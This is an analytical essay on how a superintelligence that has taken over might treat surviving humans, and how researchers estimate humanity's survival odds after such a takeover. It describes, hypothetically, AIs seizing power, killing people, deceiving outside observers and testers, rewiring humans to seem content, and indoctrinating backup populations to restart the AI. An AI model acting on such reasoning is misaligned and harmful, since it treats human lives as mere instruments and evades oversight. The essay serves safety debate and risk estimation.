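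## Working out how the survivors would be treated

An AI could keep people alive for centuries and still treat them terribly. If it chose to spare people, it would also have to decide how many to spare, how much freedom to give them, and whether to look after their health. If it spared them as a means to some other goal, it would have a reason to treat them well only as far as doing so served that goal.

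A dairy farmer who cares only about milk will treat a cow's infected udder, because the infection reduces her yield. He has no such reason to care that she misses her calf, and when her yield drops too far he sends her to slaughter. An AI with an instrumental motive would likewise improve people's lives only while

*gain to its purpose from better treatment > cost of better treatment*

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also compares people with farm animals, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Animals on factory farms suffer as a side effect of how farmers get something valuable from them. The essay argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no reason to do anything that hurts them. This is reassuring if the AI keeps people because it cares about them a little. But an AI that keeps them for research or as a backup does have a use for them, and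 they could suffer as a side effect.

The table sets out what each motive would require. The entries are inferences from the motives, since nobody has any direct evidence.

| Why the AI keeps people | How many | Freedom | Health and lifespan | When suffering matters to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | As many as the work needs | Little | Fit for work until robots replace them | When it slows the work or provokes sabotage |
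| Research | A few dozen people, or whole societies | Whatever the study allows | Whatever the study needs | When it spoils the results |
| History | Perhaps nobody living | None, or a way of life that may never change | Irrelevant if frozen bodies will do | Almost never |
| Reputation, if observers can check | Probably nearly everyone | Enough to satisfy the observers | Good | When observers could detect it |
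| Reputation, if observers see only a display | Enough for the display | None that might spoil the display | Good enough to look healthy | When it shows |
| Keeping options open | A sample, or everyone in storage | None | Suspended, if possible | When it makes people less useful later |
| Backup | Thousands at each site | Enough to live without machines | Long enough to raise and teach children | When it stops them having children or restarting the AI |
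| A test or a payment | As many as the tester or payer wants | The same | The same | When the tester or payer cares about it |

An AI with several motives for keeping humans alive would have to satisfy all of them, so one motive that required good treatment could improve life for everyone. But the AI could also use a different group of people for each motive, keeping a few contented for observers to visit and many more in laboratories.

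### Research subjects and relics

In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, one participant accepted that an AI might study people to predict aliens, but said this would not protect their quality of life or their lifespan. The subjects might be simulated people, brains in vats, or inhabitants of a staged town like the one in *The Truman Show*. If the AI re-enacted history, the participant expected the subjects to live short lives in poor conditions, as most people in the past did.

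An AI that wanted to re-create the 14th century accurately would have to include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population. If it ran that century a thousand times to see what changed, a thousand populations would go through the plague. Providing painkillers would take almost no resources, but they would alter how people behaved, so the AI would have a reason to withhold them.

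Some research would require better conditions. Frightened or lonely laboratory animals often give misleading results, and an AI that wanted to know how free, healthy people cooperate would have to keep some people free and healthy. They would be safe only until the AI moved on to a question that required harming them, such as how people cooperate in a famine.

An AI that valued people for their historical interest might not keep them alive. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves human brains in amber, or keeps a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged, as a record of what Earth was once like. They also mention "exotic scenarios" in which an AI occasionally runs emulations of people in a controlled setting, and they expect most such endings to be unhappy.

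A brain preserved in amber feels nothing, but an AI that wanted a living exhibit might do more harm because it would have a reason to stop people from changing. It could make them keep speaking the English of the 2020s and using phones from that decade, and it could prevent them from curing any disease that was common then.

An AI that only wanted to keep its options open would probably choose storage too. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author describes how a stingy superintelligence could restart humanity from genetic data. AIs pretending to be humans would raise the first children, and internet archives would supply the culture. The author admits that this would kill everyone now alive, though it would preserve humanity's future. The children would also grow up not knowing that their parents were AIs, and the AI would have no reason to tell them the truth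 unless the deception made them less useful.

### People on display

An AI that wants a good reputation has a stronger reason to treat people well, but how well depends on what observers can find out. If observers could see only people's outward behavior, the AI could make people act happy, and they could be miserable for as long as the act continued.

If the observers saw only pictures, the AI would need people who looked healthy and cheerful. If the observers could question people in private, it would need people who said they were happy and believed it. It could do this by giving them good lives or by rewiring them to be content with any life. To rule out rewiring, the observers would have to examine people's brains and know how unaltered humans think.

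Someone forced to smile while in pain is badly off, but someone the AI has rewired may feel wonderful. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, would still count the rewired person as dead. An observer who cares only about how people feel would accept the rewiring, and might even prefer it, because rewired people would never feel bad.

Honest inspection by aliens would protect people only if the aliens had a reasonable idea of human welfare. People disagree about whether a zoo animal is well off if it is healthy and long-lived but never leaves its enclosure. Aliens might disagree in the same way about humans, and an AI would aim for whatever standard it expected most of them to apply.

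### The smallest useful backup

A backup population has to avoid inbreeding, pass on its skills and survive whatever disaster destroys the AI's machines. Biologists estimate the genetic requirement using the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. With an effective size of *N*, the share of the original variation left after *g* generations is about

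(1 − 1/(2*N*))ᵍ

if we ignore new mutations. The table assumes 25 years to a generation.

| Effective population | Variation left after 300 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 96% |

The first two sizes come from a rule of thumb that the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. He suggested an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep a species able to adapt in the long term. Real populations have to be larger, because they include children and old people, and some families have more children than others. If we assume, only for illustration, three people for each effective member, an effective size of 500 means 1,500 people and 5,000 means 15,000.

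Published estimates for space settlers cover a similar range and go higher. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended that a ship traveling for several generations carry between 14,000 and 44,000 people, partly to allow for disasters on the way. In 2020, the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti put the minimum for a settlement on another planet at 110, but he was estimating how many people were needed to do the necessary work, not to maintain genetic diversity.

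The skills the AI wants to preserve could matter more than the genes. A few thousand farmers could follow written instructions for switching on a sealed copy of the AI, but they could not rebuild a chip industry if the sealed copies failed too. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people. A population of 150,000 growing by 1% a year would take nearly 600 years to reach 50 million.

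An AI that could wait that long might keep 15,000 people at each of ten separate sites, in case a disaster destroyed some of the sites. It would spare about one person in 53,000.

The survivors would need some freedom. People who relied on machines for food would die if the machines failed, so the survivors would have to farm, build and teach their children to read. But the AI would also want them to restart it after such a failure. It might raise each generation to regard this as a sacred duty, and get rid of anyone who questioned it. It would have no reason to make farm work less exhausting, or to keep people alive once they were too old to work or teach.

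### What a tester would require

If the AI thinks someone may be testing it, it should treat people the way the tester would want. Matolcsi's testers want people elsewhere to live well, so they would have no reason to reward an AI that kept a few thousand people in cages. The AI also could not fool them by making people only appear to live well, because the testers can inspect the mind of everyone in the simulation.

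The AI cannot ask the testers what standard they apply, because they won't reveal themselves before the test is over. Matolcsi proposes asking it to leave people unharmed. In their 2023 letter, Miller and his co-authors imagine humans who would reward an AI only if it kept humanity "alive and flourishing", which is more demanding. An AI that left Earth alone might meet the first standard even if people went on dying of cancer. To meet the second, it would probably have to offer them a cure. But if it forced treatment on people who didn't want it, it could fail both.

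An AI that was unsure what standard of treatment its testers required would have a reason to be generous to people, even if it had no affection for them. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that it is being tested and, if so, a 10% chance that the testers insist on good medicine, and that the reward is worth one ten-millionth of all the resources it could reach. Offering the medicine would then gain it a billionth of those resources on average, far more than the medicine would use.

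A test would give the AI a reason to treat humans well only if the testers were generous themselves. A tester who checked only whether humans were still alive would give the AI no reason to do more than keep them alive, and one who was studying the past might want it kept as harsh as it was. Aliens who bought human brain scans might not be generous either. Yudkowsky and Soares think such aliens might run the copies in a zoo for their own purposes.

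### Lives worse than death

When Miller and his co-authors published their letter, one reader worried that arguing for humanity's preservation reduces the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of enormous suffering. The reader was not sure that any of the letter's arguments would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living, but was also unsure whether the letter would change either risk much.

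If a plea works at all, it does more good than harm only if

*chance of decent lives × how good they are > chance of terrible lives × how bad they are*

where both chances count only cases in which people would otherwise have died. If terrible lives were five times as bad as decent lives were good, decent lives would have to be more than five times as likely. The number of people matters too. A reputation might require eight billion contented people, but an AI doing research could run trillions of simulated people through wars and famines.

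Greenblatt also suggests that an AI, or someone who pays it, might harm people to threaten others who care about them. He thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, though he considers any active wish to harm people fairly unlikely. Still, the threat would be most tempting if powerful beings were known to value human welfare, and the payment motive depends on the same condition.

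In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the author puts the chance of such outcomes at perhaps 1%, even under a broad definition that includes any serious warping of what people would have wanted. That low figure fits the essay's assumption that AIs will have no use for people. We should expect a higher chance if an AI keeps people because they are useful.

The usual reply is that a powerful AI would lose almost nothing by treating people well. In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman says that it would give up little by not confining people to the Solar System or to a low level of technology. For illustration, suppose the AI gave each of eight billion people 100 kilowatts, a thousand times what a body runs on and about ten times what an average American uses. The total would be about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

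The reply is right about comfort, but if good treatment takes few resources, that only removes a reason to treat people badly. The AI still needs a reason to treat them well. If good treatment would spoil an experiment or a historical exhibit, the AI will withhold it even if it takes no resources. If good treatment makes no difference to the AI's purpose, the AI won't spend even a tiny amount of resources on it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that the argument from low resource use "only helps up to a point", and that it fails unless the AI cares about humanity at least slightly.

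So the reply works only if the AI has some slight concern for people as well as a use for them. Christiano and Greenblatt both think slight concern is quite plausible. But the AI would also have to care about the right thing. Soares expects an AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" to build an improved facsimile of them. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but might end up redesigning it, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might reshape the Earth to make everyone law-abiding, or to provide plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Christiano has replied to this kind of worry that someone who wants to help a creature will normally try something else if they see that it hates the help. That is true of an AI that cares what people want, but one that only likes having contented humans around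 could change what they want instead.

Giving people freedom would also be much riskier for the AI than keeping them comfortable, because people who can build anything they like might build a rival superintelligence. An AI with only a slight concern for people could easily decide to give them excellent food and medicine but no computers.

Anyone who wants to plead with a future AI can consider how each argument would affect the survivors' treatment. An AI that expects honest inspectors or kind testers has a reason to treat people well. An AI persuaded that people would make good research subjects has a reason to keep them alive, but it may treat them badly.

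### Comfort without control

If the AI treated people well, they would live long, healthy, comfortable lives, but AIs would permanently control nearly everything. Researchers disagree about how bad that would be.

The philosopher Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. When a commenter asked what kind of disempowerment he meant, he said he mainly meant extinction or perpetual oppression, not a milder loss of control. He considers both outcomes significant but sees important ethical differences between them. He notes that if AIs tend to compromise with people instead of exterminating them, the milder outcome becomes much more likely than the harsher one.

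Shulman thinks most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the distant galaxies, so comfortable disempowerment would give them most of what they care about. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that people could keep a good deal of autonomy under a superintelligence. We live within the laws of physics without feeling that they force our decisions on us, and a superintelligence could likewise run the world in the background while people made their own choices. It could also leave them enough difficult problems to make life interesting.

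But the same essay treats the loss of nearly all cosmic resources as a serious harm. People who wanted to extend their minds could never match the strongest AIs, because they would have too little matter to build with. In the very distant future, when energy ran short everywhere, their small allowance would run out sooner and shorten their lives. The author thinks humanity could get far more by waiting, perhaps a thousand years, until it knew how to build superintelligence safely.

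Soares agrees that the loss would be enormous. He doesn't rule out humanity getting "a small future" on an asteroid that an AI has turned into a computer, or around a star if we are lucky. But he has given little thought to which is most likely, because he thinks the difference matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe. He also doubts that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, and suspects that those who say so would change their minds on reflection.

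Shulman is more convincing about what people want now. Few parents would say that their children dying and their children living comfortably were roughly equal disasters because humanity lost the galaxies either way. Soares's argument is stronger when the choice is whether to risk a takeover at all, since people who still have control can hope for both a comfortable life and a share of the universe. Someone can therefore prefer comfortable disempowerment to extinction and still think disempowerment is worth a lot of effort to avoid.

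Comfort might also be hard to keep. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called it a very fragile balance, because people would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if the AIs valued them slightly more. In the discussion of Dung's paper, another commenter feared that people who made a deal with AIs would lose what they were promised, all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion and blackmail. Such people would consume much more than they produced, and societies have often dispossessed or killed groups like this, as communist governments did with landlords.

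Dung's first commenter pointed out that rational parties usually prefer trade to war, because war is destructive and risky. That preference would help people who could still do the AI serious damage in a fight. After a takeover they could not, so their comfort would depend on what the AI cared about or on what some other powerful being offered it in exchange for keeping them comfortable.

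## Putting the motives into a survival estimate

Several people have estimated humanity's chances of surviving an AI takeover. All of the estimates are guesses, but Ryan Greenblatt explains his in enough detail to show how the AI's motives affect it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would end in human extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of all living people on average. He begins with the AI's industrial expansion, which he expects to kill everyone unless the AI has some motive to prevent it:

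1. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, worth perhaps a billionth of its resources, at about 85%.
2. He sees a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against rivals or never gets around to acting on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
3. He sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would probably overcome the obstacles in the second step, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to about 72%.
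4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which improves the odds a little more.

He concludes that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity in about 25% of takeovers, and everyone in 15%. He then considers two other causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| An AI that wants people dead or altered | 4% | Not given |
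| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or 22.5% if the causes are independent, so his total of 25% is reasonable. In the 75% of takeovers that somebody survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. Averaged over all takeovers, roughly half of people die.

By his figures, the AI lacks a sufficient motive in about 28% of takeovers, and he says that everyone dies if it has no motive at all. Yet he puts extinction from industrial expansion at only 15%. Slow expansion might explain a few points of the gap. The rest seem to be cases in which most people die and some live, but he doesn't explain what would save the survivors.

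Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and his estimates have changed over time. In 2023, in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. He later edited this to 40% for killing more than half of humanity and 20% for killing more than 99%. In the discussion of his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to maybe 35%, and put "something which is effectively like extinction" at maybe 25%. If the 25% also refers to industrial expansion alone, his total for extinction would rise to about 32%.

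### Kindness and payment

Greenblatt's 85% estimate covers both an AI that cares about people and an AI that spares them in trade for a reward from someone else. The Redwood Research notes don't separate the two. When a commenter asked how much each contributed, Greenblatt guessed 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own concern, but added that he didn't really know.

Greenblatt later estimated the two motives separately. He gave a 35% chance that an AI cares enough about people to spend one part in 10 billion of its resources on them. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If both conditions always held and the motives were independent, the AI would have at least one of them 84% of the time, almost exactly his original figure. If the conditions held only half the time,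 that would fall to 59%. Greenblatt also accepts that the motives are correlated. If humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans, he would expect AIs to be less kind and others to offer less in trade.

His 85% therefore depends heavily on rewards from aliens, simulators or distant civilizations. He doesn't count an AI's wish to study people, keep its options open or have a backup. On his figures, the AI has neither of the motives he does count in 15% of takeovers, so these other motives could supply a missing reason to spare people in at most that 15%.

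### Other estimates

Christiano wrote in 2023 that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people. He worried about wars between AIs, killings by weak AIs during a takeover, and AIs whose preferences conflict with human survival. He thought all three were more likely than an AI killing people simply because it didn't care about them and wanted the resources. If he is right, a weak instrumental motive to keep humans alive would help most in the least likely of the four cases.

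The commenter on Greenblatt's notes who gave 5–10% to trade with aliens was much more pessimistic, and put the chance that an AI would have any reason to care about keeping people alive at no more than 10–15%. They gave only about 1% to the AI caring about people for their own sake and 1% to trade with humans in other branches of the universe. The figure for caring is so low because developers who had made an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good reason to expect less kindness from AIs that take over than from AIs in general. But 1% seems too low, because an AI could easily care enough to give up a billionth of its resources for people and still seize power.

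Another commenter put the chance that trade would save people from something like death at less than 50%, and the chance that kindness would at most about 25%. The commenter's personal estimates were much lower for both. They expected an AI to store copies of people rather than keep them alive, because it could sell the copies to more kinds of buyer. Curious aliens might want an untouched copy from the 21st century, and kind ones could have the AI rebuild the Solar System and revive everyone. The AI would lose only the few buyers who required that people be kept alive throughout. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad for people as death. But an AI has to choose before it knows who will bid, which favors storage.

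In 2026, a writer on LessWrong argued that a takeover would probably kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. The writer reasoned that people would fight back once they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. The writer compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill no one, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak for an AI that has already won, because it can choose how many people to leave alive.

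The writer's overall forecast, which includes futures with no takeover, has three parts:

- a 29% chance that everyone dies, or that a tiny fraction of humanity survives in something like a zoo
- an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%

The writer says this means that a takeover would kill about 89% of humanity in expectation. The writer doesn't show the calculation, but the figure fits if takeovers happen only in the first two cases and kill half of humanity, on average, in the second, which gives (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. That would leave out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers plausible.

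The first case also groups extinction with a human zoo, which Greenblatt would not count as extinction. An AI that wanted research subjects or a backup might keep such a zoo, so we can't tell from the writer's forecast how often these motives would prevent extinction.

| Source | Outcome, given a takeover | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Everyone dies within 300 years | About 25% |
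| Greenblatt, 2025 | Average share of people killed | About 50% |
| Commenter on Greenblatt's notes | The AI has any reason to care about keeping people alive | 10–15% at most |
| LessWrong writer, 2026 | Average share of people killed | About 89% |
| LessWrong writer, 2026 | Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction lives in a zoo | About 78% (29 / 37, on the same assumption) |

Estimates of "doom" are even harder to compare. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, about 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. Two people who expect the same future could therefore report very different chances of doom.

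### Estimating the effect of one motive

None of these estimates shows how much a particular instrumental motive contributes. We can estimate that by multiplying four chances:

*chance that the motive saves people = chance that the AI has it × chance that it requires living people × chance that it outweighs the cost and risk × chance that it lasts until the chosen date*

Take an AI that might keep people for research, and choose a date 300 years after the takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the AI wants to study people and a 20% chance that scans and emulations won't do. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that the research is worth the cost and risk, and a 50% chance that the AI still needs living people after 300 years. The result is

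0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035, or 3.5%.

Raising the chance that scans and emulations wouldn't be adequate substitutes from 20% to 60% would raise the result to 10.5%, while becoming certain that the research was worth the resources and risk would raise it only to 5%. With these numbers, someone who wants a better estimate should spend more time on the substitutes than on the resources and risk.

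We have to estimate each chance after the first on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The research motive will probably end when emulations become good enough to replace people. So if emulations have already proved inadequate, the motive is likely to last longer than we would otherwise expect. Someone who forgot this might put the last chance at 20% instead of 50% and get a final estimate of 1.4%.

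The result is also very sensitive to errors in the guesses. If all four were too high by a factor of 1.5, the true figure would be 0.7%. If all four were too low by the same factor, it would be about 17%, with the third chance capped at 100%.

### Overlap with caring

A motive improves humanity's chances only in cases where nothing else would have saved people:

*increase in the chance of survival = chance that the motive saves people × chance that nothing else does*

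Suppose that an AI's caring about people would by itself save them half the time, and that the research motive is independent of it. If the research motive alone would save people 3.5% of the time, it adds only 1.75 percentage points, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51.75%. If it would save them 10.5% of the time, it adds 5.25 points.

The gain is even smaller with Greenblatt's figures. The research motive probably could not stop an AI that wanted people dead or had to kill them to win, so it would mainly help with the 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, lowering it by about half a percentage point. Instrumental motives matter most to people who doubt that an AI would care about humans. For someone who thinks everything else has only a 10% chance of saving people, the research motive adds about 3.2 points to the chance of survival.

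But the motives may not be independent. Training that makes an AI fascinated by human minds might also make it care about people. If caring would have saved people anyway in three-quarters of the cases where the research motive does, the research motive adds less than one point. If an AI that cared about people would refuse to experiment on them, though, the two motives would tend to occur in different AIs, and the research motive would add nearly the full 3.5 points.

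### Common errors

The most tempting mistake is to count stored scans as survivors. In the research example, this leaves out the 20% chance that the AI needs living people, which raises the estimate from 3.5% to 17.5%. Greenblatt agrees that uploads an AI never runs are dead. He expects that an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because it would take so few resources, but that motive is separate and needs its own estimate.

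Another mistake is to add up the probabilities of motives that depend on the same thing. If each of Turchin's 40 or so arguments had a 3.5% chance of saving humanity, adding them would give an impossible 140%. Treating them as independent would still give too high a figure if they all fail whenever scans are good enough. The table uses the numbers from the research example for every motive.

| Number of motives | Added together | Independent | All need scans to be inadequate |
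|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 35% | 30% | 17% |
| 40 | 140% | 76% | 20% |

The last column cannot exceed 20%, because that is the chance that scans are inadequate. One good argument that an AI would need living people could therefore raise the survival estimate more than thirty new reasons for it to be interested in them.

An estimate can also leave out motives to kill. One sign of this is that it starts with an indifferent AI and every further consideration raises the chance of survival. One LessWrong commenter asked Christiano why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness might not devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano replied that spite would bring an AI little benefit during training, so it was much less likely to develop there than in human evolution. His argument is a reason to give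 such motives a low probability, as Greenblatt does with his 4% chance of extinction, but not to ignore them.

Estimates that begin after the AI has won leave out deaths during the takeover. Readers of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and might release a virus to simplify its plans. Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI could quietly build up power instead of provoking a response. The readers objected that people who seize a country usually want subjects to rule, and that an AI would not.

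The point about coups is a good one, but an AI gains less from each further death as resistance weakens. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve its chances much more than killing 30%. It probably wouldn't, and killing the last few thousand would help even less. So it makes sense that he expects the takeover itself to kill a quarter of humanity on average but to cause extinction only 5% of the time.

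All these figures assume that a takeover happens. Greenblatt added this to his conclusion at the request of a reader who had to search his notes to confirm it. If the chance of a takeover were an illustrative 35%, his 25% estimate for extinction would come to about 9% overall, and the 1.75 points that the research motive added would shrink to about 0.6.
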